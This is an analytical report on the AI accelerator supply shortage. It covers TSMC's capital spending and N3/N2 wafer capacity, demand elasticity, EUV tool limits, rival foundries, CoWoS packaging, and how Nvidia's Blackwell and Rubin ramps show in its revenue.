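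It is harder to say whether fear of rivals played much part in TSMC's decision to loosen its budget. On a call in October, Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, as a company worried about competition might. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain were struck by how openly TSMC asserted its bargaining power on the same call. TSMC is even discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, the chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC runs it. Strong orders and TSMC's own checks on data centres may have been enough to loosen its budget without a serious rival. If so, Thompson was too pessimistic about what would persuade TSMC to spend more.

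TSMC is still somewhat cautious about expanding. An analyst asked when the additional $100 billion that TSMC had announced for Arizona would produce chips, and Wei answered that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". TSMC can therefore delay much of the announced expansion if demand weakens. CNAS also reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and that it reserves some capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

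### When a moving bottleneck prolongs the shortage

How long a shortage lasts depends more on when suppliers invest than on whether there is a next bottleneck, because every supply chain has a scarcest input. Suppose packaging, wafers and memory each take three years to expand. Expanding all three takes three years if the suppliers start together, but nine if each waits until its own product becomes the limit.

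CNAS describes how an expected electricity shortage can lead to a chip shortage. A cloud company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips because it couldn't power more. Chipmakers see weaker demand and build less. When the electricity arrives, there aren't enough chips.

Forecasters can badly misjudge when a bottleneck will end, and Bajarin gives an example. An August 2023 forecast put the industry's CoWoS packaging capacity at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and gave little chance of packaging remaining a serious bottleneck after 2024. By January 2025, another forecast put TSMC's capacity alone at more than 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Even so, packaging was still tight in July 2026.

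In this case, the expected capacity roughly tripled and the same input was still short, which doesn't quite fit Bajarin's summary of the period, "Each fix exposed the next constraint". Growth in demand explains the continued shortage better than a moving bottleneck does.

The next shortage may be in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. CNAS expects a shortage because AI agents rely on CPUs for tasks such as browsing the web. The added demand for CPUs would put more pressure on TSMC, which also makes most advanced CPUs.

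Bajarin's account of the gigacycle weakens this part of the case. If processors, memory, packaging and networking are all short at once, their makers have a reason to expand at the same time. That looks more like the three-year version of the example than the nine-year one, and Goldberg uses the same reasoning to forecast a glut in 2028. The moving bottleneck prolongs the shortage only if at least one important supplier holds back from expanding while the others build.

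### Whether cheaper computing raises total use

Those who expect the shortage to last argue that better chips and software make it worse, even though each accelerator does more work. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Bajarin (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, applies this "Jevons paradox" to inference, the running of trained AI models, and says that consumption grows faster than the cost falls.

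Whether that happens depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose an improvement lets each accelerator do *k* times as much work, and the price of the work falls to 1/*k* of what it was. Economists measure the response with a number called the price elasticity of demand, written ε, so that use grows by a factor of *k*^ε. Each accelerator now does *k* times as much, so the number of accelerators needed changes by a factor of:

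k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

Efficiency gains increase the number of accelerators the industry needs if ε, the elasticity of use with respect to efficiency, is above 1, and reduce it if ε is below 1. If efficiency doubles and ε is 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its old level, so the industry needs 41% more accelerators. If ε is 0.5, use rises only 1.4 times, and the industry needs 29% fewer.

CNAS argues that growing demand has so far outweighed efficiency gains. As one sign of this, it cites the price of renting an H100, which was higher in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although performance per dollar normally improves by around 30% a year. That comparison depends heavily on the starting date, since H100s cost far more to rent during the 2023 rush. The rise in rents between October 2025 and March 2026 is better evidence, because an ageing chip would normally have become cheaper to rent over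 those months.

But a rising rent doesn't show that ε is above 1, because AI models were also improving. According to CNAS, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, and Chiam and colleagues attribute much of its growth in February to its coding agent, Claude Code. Customers who pay for an agent because it can now do the job would have bought more computing even if the price had stayed the same. Estimating ε requires measuring how use changes when the price falls but model quality stays about the same.

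Wei made a version of the Jevons argument in October, predicting that wider use of open AI models would make AI more efficient and easier to adopt, and so increase demand for advanced chips. He may be right, but his company sells advanced chips, so he would be expected to think so.

The distinction matters for how long the shortage lasts. Demand that grows because AI can do new things could slow sharply if progress stalled for a year or two. The response to lower prices could also weaken as people run out of useful things to do with more AI. If it weakened enough for ε to fall below 1, better software could ease the shortage within months, because companies can install it on accelerators they already own without waiting for new factories.

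### What has to be true at the same time

Slow construction, cautious suppliers and a series of bottlenecks can together cause a shortage that lasts several years, but it would fade if demand stopped growing. Suppose demand levelled off at 100 while capacity was 60, and cautious suppliers built only three-quarters of the shortfall in each round of construction. Capacity would reach 90 after the first round and 97.5 after the second, and a modest price rise would probably close the remaining gap.

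Growing demand isn't enough to make the shortage last either. If suppliers expect the growth and build for it, the new factories will meet it when they open. For queues to last until about 2030, demand has to keep growing quickly and suppliers have to keep planning for less demand than they get. Cheaper computing could cause that growth, but so could better AI models, so the case for a lasting shortage doesn't depend on the Jevons paradox.

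For the shortage to last, only one hard-to-replace supplier has to keep underbuilding, because the scarcest input limits total output. If memory makers or ASML, which supplies EUV tools, expanded too slowly, AI chips would still be scarce even if TSMC expanded aggressively. So a remedy that makes only TSMC less cautious, such as a strong rival foundry, can't end the shortage by itself.

Suppliers also have to keep holding prices down, since high enough prices would end the queues.

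Continued underbuilding looks less likely at the end of 2026 than it did in January. TSMC has raised its budget, customers are signing contracts that share the risk, and suppliers of nearly every input are expanding. A shortage in 2030 would probably require demand to exceed the substantial growth that companies already plan for, or one essential supplier to stay cautious while the others expand.

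## How fast TSMC and its rivals can add leading-edge wafers

In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It spent $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the investment app Longport. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported in October that the budget was unchanged. TSMC has not given a budget for 2027. Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and analysts' average forecast is $75 billion, according to 张. The average forecast is about a fifth more than the 2026 budget.

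On its July call, TSMC said that 70–80% of the 2026 budget, or roughly $42–51 billion, would go to advanced processes. About 10% would go to specialty processes, and the rest to packaging, testing and making masks (the stencils for printing chips). Wei attributed the July increase to higher customer demand and more expensive equipment. The part of the increase that covers higher equipment prices does not add any wafers.

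TSMC has plenty of money to expand. In the third quarter, it spent NT$443 billion on factories and equipment, less than half of the roughly NT$920 billion its operations brought in. It ended the quarter with about $126 billion in cash and securities. The pace of expansion therefore depends on how much capacity TSMC's managers are willing to build and how quickly builders and equipment makers can deliver it.

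### Which fabs open before 2028

In October Wei said TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction. Over the next several years it will build 13 chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. The trade site SemiWiki counts nine new or converted fab phases in each of 2025 and 2026, twice TSMC's historical average. (A phase is a section of a fab that TSMC equips and starts up as a unit.)

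Many of these fabs will make nothing until 2028 or later. The dates below come mostly from the October call.

| Site | Process | Start of volume production | Wafers before 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Late 2025, with more phases since | Many |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new fab | N3 | First half of 2027 | Some |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Few |
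| Tainan, a further fab | N3 | First half of 2028 | None |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 | None |
| Arizona, July's additional $100 billion | N2 and newer, plus packaging | No firm date | Probably none |

TSMC's N2 (2nm) fabs matter most in the near term. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five are ramping up in 2026, which TSMC calls the most aggressive expansion in its history.

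TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona brings its total commitment there to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would pay for perhaps four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. Much of the $265 billion has no timetable, so it is a poor guide to supply this decade.

The second Arizona fab also shows how little TSMC can speed up a project. According to TrendForce, TSMC had finished the building by April and planned to start production in the second half of 2027. By October it had settled on the third quarter, slightly ahead of plan. Even with a finished building and eager customers, TSMC needs at least 15 months to install the equipment and start production.

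Output rises slowly after a fab opens. Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026), which summarises an interview with an industry expert, puts the capacity of a standard N3 phase at 25,000 wafers a month and the ramp-up at about a year. If a phase opened in the middle of 2027 and its output rose evenly over 12 months, it would make about 37,500 wafers by the end of the year, an eighth of its full annual capacity. Two such phases would add only about 3% to what the existing N3 lines could make in 2027. TSMC can therefore open two N3 fabs in 2027 and still expect supply to be tighter that year.

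### How much capacity this adds

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each process, so outsiders have to estimate it. Global Semi Research estimated N3 capacity at more than 150,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 160,000 to 175,000 for the second quarter of 2026. That is consistent with Global Semi Research's forecast of about 200,000 by the end of 2026. The firm expects 250,000 in 2027 and more than 300,000 in 2028, if three more phases open that year and add 70,000 to 80,000.

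SemiWiki puts TSMC's N2 capacity at 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, though some estimates go as high as 140,000. TSMC expects yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. At a spring symposium, it projected growth of about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said in July that the figure was now higher.

Putting these estimates together gives a rough picture, in thousands of wafers a month:

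| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3 | 200 | 250 | 325 |
| N2 family | 90 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 290 | 430 | 585 |
| Growth over the year | | 48% | 36% |

The N3 row leaves out Arizona and Japan, so it may be too low for 2028. But TSMC may equip some of the later N3 phases for N2 instead, since the two processes use much of the same equipment. The growth rates are probably accurate to within about ten percentage points.

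Growth of nearly 50% in a year is very fast for a company whose total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. If TSMC is also right that 2027 will be tighter, demand for these wafers must be growing even faster. That is consistent with TSMC's January forecast that its AI revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year over five years. In July, Wei said the outlook was stronger.

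How long the gap takes to close depends heavily on demand growth after 2027. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei in July that analysts were assuming demand for N3 and newer processes was 30 to 50% above supply, and asked if the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap".

Suppose demand is 50% above supply at the end of 2027, and capacity then grows by 36% a year. If demand stops growing, the gap closes in about 16 months. If demand grows by 20% a year, the gap closes in a little over three years. If demand grows by 30% a year, the gap takes about nine years to close, and TSMC is unlikely to keep expanding capacity by 36% a year for that long.

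### Getting more from existing fabs

TSMC has several ways to make more N3 wafers without waiting for a new building, such as converting equipment from N5, the previous process family. Global Semi Research describes a conversion at Fab 15B in Taichung, a plant for older processes that had long run at about 70% of capacity. TSMC hopes to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year by installing N3 equipment in the plant's spare space. The cleanroom and staff are already there, so this is much quicker than building a fab.

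Converting older lines was most attractive while they had spare capacity. Fab 15B has been running at full capacity since late 2025, and Nvidia still needs the N5 family for Blackwell, so further conversions may ease the shortage of one AI chip while worsening the shortage of another.

TSMC also shares work between fabs. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and N5 and N3 use some of the same equipment for the later ones. If an N3 fab has another plant make some of the layers, it can use its own equipment for more wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected this and other measures to push N3 production above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

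TSMC's accounts suggest that these efforts are working. N3 rose from 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while total revenue rose 16%. N3 revenue therefore grew about 28% in three months, before any of the new N3 fabs had opened. N5 revenue was roughly flat. Prices or a different mix of chips may explain some of the N3 increase, but TSMC was probably also shipping many more wafers.

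The largest source of extra AI wafers has been capacity that used to go to other customers. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI's share of N3 output rises from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. If total N3 output grows by 25%, as Global Semi Research's figures suggest, AI's N3 wafers increase by about 80%. They would increase by only 25% if AI's share stayed the same, so most of AI's gain in 2027 comes from displacing phone and PC chips.

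By then that source is nearly used up. With AI at 86%, taking every remaining N3 wafer would add just 16% to its supply.

N2 frees N3 capacity for AI accelerators even before many of them use N2, because phone chips are moving to it. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that Apple had used most N3 capacity the year before and was moving to N2. But AI chips will also move to N2 and compete with phone chips for capacity there.

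Dylan Patel also said that Google asked TSMC for more wafers after its AI products took off in late 2025, and that TSMC replied it was sold out and could perhaps offer another 5 to 10% for 2026. Nvidia had ordered much earlier and had been willing to sign orders it could not cancel.

### How many accelerators phone wafers could make

If phone sales fall, TSMC can give more N3 wafers to AI. Chiam and colleagues expect 700,000 extra Rubins from a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers (about 109,000), which is about 6.4 Rubins per wafer.

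The size of the chip suggests a much higher number. Each Rubin contains two large processor dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer). Each is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, this gives 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 dies, enough for 30 Rubins. If we assume that 60% of the dies work, one wafer is enough for 18 Rubins. At that rate, 109,000 wafers would make almost 2 million Rubins, nearly three times the SemiAnalysis estimate.

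The CPUs and network switches in a Rubin system are also made on N3, which probably explains much of the gap. If they took as much silicon as the Rubins, a wafer would support nine Rubins instead of 18. Nine is still 40% above 6.4, but lower yield in the early months of production could account for the rest.

A figure from Dylan Patel supports this explanation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, that is 350,000 Rubins using 2.8 kilowatts each, which is plausible if that includes the supporting chips and cooling. At 18 per wafer, each would get only about one kilowatt, less than the Rubin alone draws. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so they could share an error, but they are consistent if the firm is counting all the N3 silicon in a system.

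The estimate of 700,000 is therefore reasonable for complete systems. If Nvidia already had enough CPUs and switches, the same wafers could make more than twice as many Rubins, provided it could also get the memory and packaging. By Patel's figure, the 109,000 wafers are enough for about two gigawatts.

### Cleanrooms, staff and EUV tools

A lack of cleanroom space is the main limit on new N3 capacity for now. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected it to keep TSMC's output below demand for the next two years.

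Staffing also limits how fast TSMC can expand. Global Semi Research's expert says TSMC will probably delay three N3 phases until 2028 because it doesn't have enough people to start them while also expanding N2. TSMC can't solve this quickly by spending more, because the new fabs need experienced engineers and so do the existing ones.

Once the buildings are ready, equipment could become the limit. Dylan Patel argued on the podcast that ASML, the only maker of EUV tools, would be the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He based this on a calculation of how much AI capacity the world's EUV tools can support.

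A gigawatt of Rubins needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The N5 and memory wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumes that a tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes

Making a gigawatt of chips a year takes 3.4 tools (2 million divided by 591,000), which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these tools. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

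The 200 gigawatts is an upper limit, because it assumes that no EUV tool makes phone or PC chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use only about a quarter of that capacity. EUV tools would limit AI chips in 2030 only if several companies wanted to build on that scale, or if a large share of the tools still made other products.

In a SemiWiki forum discussion of the article by Chiam and colleagues, a reader pointed out a possible error in the calculation. ASML specifies 165 to 220 wafers an hour for its recent tools, two to three times Patel's figure of 75. The reader estimated that the higher speed would raise the ceiling to 400 or 500 gigawatts.

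The specified speeds assume a fairly low dose of light, and the reader wondered if TSMC uses about twice as much. Doubling the dose would at most halve the tools' speed, so a tool rated at 220 wafers an hour would still process at least 110. That would put the ceiling at about 300 gigawatts. Older tools are slower, so the figure for the whole fleet could be closer to Patel's 200 gigawatts. But Patel said he was leaving out future gains in speed, which makes his figure look low for 2030.

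Patel's argument is stronger as a claim about what limits growth. On his figures, the number of EUV tools rises by about 19% a year from the end of 2026 to 2030. TSMC could expand faster than that for a while by buying a larger share of the tools or getting more wafers from each. But it would struggle to keep growing by 36% a year, the rate in the table for 2028, unless ASML increased production faster than Patel expects.

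On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028. He gave no figure, so it is hard to say how much this changes Patel's forecast. A tool that ASML ships in 2028 still needs a finished fab and months of installation, so most of the extra wafers would come in 2029 or later. ASML's next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, won't help TSMC sooner, because TSMC plans to start using them in 2030.

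### Did TSMC foresee the equipment shortage?

In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company planned with toolmakers well in advance, and "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". In October he again said TSMC planned ahead with suppliers, but he acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. He did not repeat the assurance about bottlenecks in the transcript that 张 published.

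The July statement was already a little surprising. In June, Wang had reported that Wei said chipmaking equipment was in short supply. On the July call, Wei said TSMC was paying inflated prices for tools and sometimes had to spend more to get past a bottleneck.

The statements don't quite contradict each other. Huang was talking about TSMC's own plans, and a company that reserves tools early can carry out its plans even when the market is tight. But TSMC may have limited those plans to the tools it knew it could get. In that case, tool supply wouldn't hold up the plans, but customers would still get fewer wafers than they want.

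TSMC probably can't expand as much as it likes, although some investors took the July statement to mean that it could. The October version matters for 2027 and 2028 because TSMC would struggle to add much to its plans at short notice, even if its managers became more optimistic.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung is the most advanced alternative to TSMC. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips, the AI5 and AI6, though Tesla is also developing both with TSMC. Samsung has also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Its memory business is earning enough to pay for new fabs.

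Samsung's weakness is yield, the share of dies that work. Sohail puts the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process, its equivalent of TSMC's N2, at about 60%, and says customers see Samsung more as a backup to TSMC than a replacement.

A 60% yield could be much worse than it sounds for AI chips. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without any is:

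Y = e^(−AD)

Suppose the 60% refers to a phone-sized die of 100 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only about 1% of 858-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects. Designers partly get around this by switching off faulty sections of a chip and selling the rest, or by using several smaller dies. Even so, a process good enough for phone chips may be far too expensive for the largest accelerators.

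Chiam and colleagues point out that Intel has strong support from the US government, and that an American customer would please the administration by moving work there. So far, though, AI chip designers have shown more interest in Intel's packaging than in its wafers. Extra packaging capacity increases chip supply only when packaging is the bottleneck. Wei welcomed Intel's packaging in July because customers who can package more chips will buy more wafers from TSMC.

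Wei doubts that Samsung or Intel can take much business from TSMC soon. He said it takes about five years to choose a process, test it, prepare capacity and reach high volume. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim agrees with Thompson's account of why customers rarely switch. Customers who began working with Samsung or Intel a few years ago could get wafers sooner, but by Wei's estimate, a company that starts in late 2026 should not expect many before late 2031.

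More foundries wouldn't necessarily mean more chips. Samsung and Intel also buy their EUV tools from ASML, so if those tools limit production, each one that goes to Samsung is one fewer for TSMC. If TSMC gets more working dies from each tool than Samsung does, this could even reduce the total number of accelerators. Rivals add the most supply when the limit is cleanroom space, staff or TSMC's caution about expanding.

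Terafab, the Musk companies' planned factory, is too uncertain to count on. Its talks with TSMC continue, and Wei said several kinds of partnership were possible. TSMC has also sent a team to Texas to assess sites for its own expansion. If Terafab goes ahead on Wei's terms, with TSMC running the plant, it would be more like another TSMC fab than a competitor. Musk's companies could contribute money and a building, but TSMC already has plenty of money, and its engineers would have to run one more plant. Wei says a fab usually takes two to three years to build, so even if construction began at once, Terafab would not produce significant output before 2029.

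### TSMC's outlook and prices

At TSMC's June shareholder meeting, CEO C.C. Wei said it would be a long time before the company could meet customer demand (Morales, 2026). In July, he forecast strong demand until 2029 or 2030. In October, TSMC said it had seen no sign of demand weakening.

TSMC has an interest in saying this. Customers who expect a shortage order earlier and commit to more, and shareholders like to hear that demand is strong. TSMC also had reason to reassure investors on the day of the October call. Asian chip shares were falling sharply, as 박 reports, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could pay for their plans.

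TSMC's spending makes the forecast more believable, because the company will have to pay for the fabs even if demand disappoints, and it checks its customers' plans before it builds. It is spending heavily to equip fabs that open in 2027 and 2028, which is strong evidence that it expects demand in those years. The spending is weaker evidence for 2030, because TSMC can still postpone much of the Arizona programme.

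TSMC is also holding back on price increases. According to Morales, Wei told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable. Dylan Patel said in March that memory makers were raising prices steeply while TSMC was not. However, Sohail expects TSMC to raise N3 prices by 15%. That would be hard to reconcile with Wei's promise, but it would be much smaller than the fourfold or fivefold increases that Wei said customers could not survive.

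Raising wafer prices by 15% would not end the queue. If demand is 50% above supply, orders have to fall by a third. Even if orders fell in inverse proportion to price, they would drop by only about 13%. The drop would probably be much smaller, because wafers are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and a company that is short of computing power won't cancel an accelerator order because wafers cost slightly more.

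Low prices may also slow the construction of new fabs. In the earlier example, TSMC turns down a fab that would earn it $10 billion if demand were strong and lose it $20 billion if demand were weak. If charging more when demand was strong raised the gain to $25 billion, TSMC would build the fab at even odds. Keeping prices low helps TSMC's customers stay healthy and loyal and gives them less reason to fund a rival, but it also reduces TSMC's reward for taking the risk of building more.

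## Chip packaging and the growth of Blackwell supply

Turning a finished N3 wafer into working accelerators takes several more steps, including CoWoS packaging, which ran short before the wafers did. Packaging capacity has since grown much faster than TSMC's total wafer capacity, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled in the 21 months to October 2026. Neither increase is much evidence of whether the N3 shortage is ending.

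### How CoWoS works and why it ran short first

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of the steps. TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, on a separate wafer. It places finished processors and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, which connects them. Then it cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a substrate, the small board that links the chip to the rest of the server. CoWoS capacity in wafers a month therefore refers to interposer wafers, not the wafers the processors are made on.

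Accelerators need the interposer because each HBM stack has more than a thousand data connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can fit in the same space. For Blackwell, TSMC uses a newer version of CoWoS called CoWoS-L. Small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring and a cheaper material makes up the rest of the interposer, so TSMC can make it larger than would be practical with one piece of silicon.

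When orders for AI chips jumped in 2023, suppliers could meet some of the demand for fabrication and memory with capacity built for other products. Nvidia's H100 used the N5 family of processes, which TSMC had already built on a large scale for phones, and memory makers could convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. But very few products had needed CoWoS packaging, so there were hardly any existing lines to switch to AI chips.

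Packaging is also risky to rush because the manufacturer has already spent most of the money by then. If one package in ten fails, it loses a tenth of its good processors and a tenth of its good memory.

### How fast packaging capacity is growing

All published figures for CoWoS capacity are press reports or outside estimates, not company statements. They put capacity at about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives a figure of at least 200,000 for 2027 and attributes it to "market chatter". The 2028 figure of 260,000 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

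| | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth since the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 75,000 | |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | 60–73% |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | at least 54–67% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | up to 30% |

The 2028 figure is probably a better guide to the direction of growth than to its exact size. It implies that capacity doubles in two years, or grows by about 41% a year. The estimates for N3 and N2 wafers combined imply growth of 48% in 2027 and 36% in 2028, so packaging and wafers seem to be growing at a similar pace, as one would expect if TSMC plans its packaging around its wafers.

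Packaging growth at a similar pace may not be enough, though. Phone chips don't use CoWoS, so each N3 wafer that TSMC moves from phones to accelerators raises demand for packaging even if the total supply of wafers stays the same. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the number of N3 wafers used for AI grows by about 80% in 2027, faster than the reported growth in packaging. But Rubin will replace some Blackwells, which frees the packaging those Blackwells would have used. The estimates are too rough to show which effect is larger.

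TSMC can add packaging capacity faster than wafer capacity if it already has a building. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. Equipment ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, so much of the increase to 200,000 wafers would come too late for most of 2027's production.

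Packaging is cheap compared with wafers. TSMC set aside 10 to 20% of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, for packaging, testing, masks and smaller items. It could afford some spare packaging capacity, but has little reason to build any while it expects wafers to run out first.

### Was packaging easing in 2026?

In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing". In July, Wei said it was limiting his customers' growth. Both could have been right, since a shortage can ease for months and still limit growth.

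Wafer supply may also have increased. TSMC was getting more N3 wafers out of its existing fabs, and N3 revenue rose by about 28% in the third quarter. If TSMC had planned its packaging capacity for fewer wafers than it eventually made, packaging would have become the bottleneck.

Wei welcomed Intel's packaging, saying it would help TSMC sell more wafers, but more packaging can't raise N3 sales if TSMC has already sold every N3 wafer it can make. His remark makes sense if he meant wafers on other processes or from fabs that had yet to open. His remark is weaker evidence that packaging was limiting the supply of N3 accelerators in July.

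Wei has some support from before the call. Nine days earlier, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other designers were short of both advanced wafers and CoWoS. Wang (2026) is not separate evidence, because *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* is a report of the call itself.

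SemiAnalysis was probably right that wafers had become a more important limit than packaging, but too optimistic about how soon packaging would stop mattering. AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to expect a packaging bottleneck through at least 2028. The reported capacity figures don't establish that the bottleneck will last that long, because they don't cover demand in 2028.

### Intel's EMIB and the outside packagers

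Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) does a similar job to CoWoS without an interposer wafer. Intel sets small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two chips need dense wiring between them. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which helps deliver power to large accelerators.

Google and Amazon are the main candidates to use Intel's EMIB packaging. Chiam and colleagues say that both companies were already adopting it to different degrees in March, Google for its TPU and Amazon for its Trainium. A chip designer has to plan for EMIB from the start, so Nvidia couldn't simply send Blackwell processors to Intel when TSMC's packaging lines were full. But Nvidia can still benefit, because each TPU that Intel packages leaves room on TSMC's lines for another chip.

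EMIB-T is new, so it is a less dependable source of supply. When an analyst asked Wei what TSMC would do if the technology had small problems and customers came to TSMC for help, he said only that TSMC would do whatever it could for its customers. If EMIB-T were late, Google and Amazon would need CoWoS capacity that TSMC hadn't planned for, and the packaging queue would grow.

Designers can also use companies that package and test chips for others, such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. TSMC's customers have used them for CoWoS work before. Nvidia, for example, used Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China. AsiaAI.FYI reports that orders TSMC can't handle are now going to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry.

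These alternatives make a packaging shortage easier to work around than a shortage of N3 wafers, which have no close substitute. Packaging would stay short until 2030 only if TSMC, Intel and several outside firms all built too little capacity. That seems unlikely, although packaging could easily run short again for a year or so.

### Blackwell's ramp and the handover to Rubin

In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed one of the masks for its Blackwell chip to improve yield. Huang later said that a design flaw had caused the low yield and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. Volume production began in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for that quarter.

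Nvidia doesn't publish the number of accelerators it ships, so revenue is the best public record of how supply has grown. The figures below cover all data-centre products, including networking.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue, $ billion | Growth on the quarter | Main products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 35.6 | | Hopper, with $11 billion of Blackwell |
| April 2025 | 39.1 | 10% | Blackwell overtakes Hopper |
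| July 2025 | 41.1 | 5% | Blackwell |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 25% | Blackwell; about $2 billion of Hopper |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 22% | Blackwell |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 21% | Blackwell |
| July 2026 | 89 | 18% | Blackwell |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 21% | Blackwell, with $20 billion of Rubin |

Blackwell's data-centre revenue grew 17% in Nvidia's slow quarter in mid-2025, while total data-centre revenue grew 5%, according to Quiver Quantitative. By the autumn, an improved version called Blackwell Ultra was in full production, and Nvidia reported data-centre growth of 25%. The older Hopper chips brought in only about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's call.

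Nvidia began shipping Rubin in volume in August 2026, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). (Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027.) The company predicted that Rubin would bring in about a fifth of data-centre revenue in the next quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That was 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported.

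Without Rubin, data-centre revenue would have been about $87.6 billion, slightly less than the previous quarter's $89 billion, so all of the growth came from Rubin. The $20 billion figure for Rubin is rounded, and one quarter may not show a trend, but Blackwell seems to have stopped growing about two years after it entered volume production.

Nvidia calls the Rubin ramp the fastest in its history, although it gave no shipment count, as Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out. The claim is true in dollars. It is less impressive in physical terms, because Nvidia earns more from each gigawatt of data centre with every generation. In August it put its potential revenue at $25 billion a gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. At those rates, the first quarter of each ramp works out as:

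Blackwell: 11 / 25 = 0.44 gigawatts

Rubin: 20 / 40 = 0.5 gigawatts

Rubin's first quarter was nearly twice as large as Blackwell's in revenue but only about 14% larger in gigawatts. Both gigawatt estimates are probably too low, because the rates used to convert revenue to gigawatts assume that customers buy everything they can from Nvidia, including networking. If customers bought less of this extra equipment with Rubin than with Blackwell, the true difference in gigawatts would be larger.

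Nvidia said that a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation. That is about 353,000 per gigawatt, or 2.8 kilowatts each, almost exactly what the SemiAnalysis wafer estimates implied. At that rate, half a gigawatt would be roughly 175,000 Rubins.

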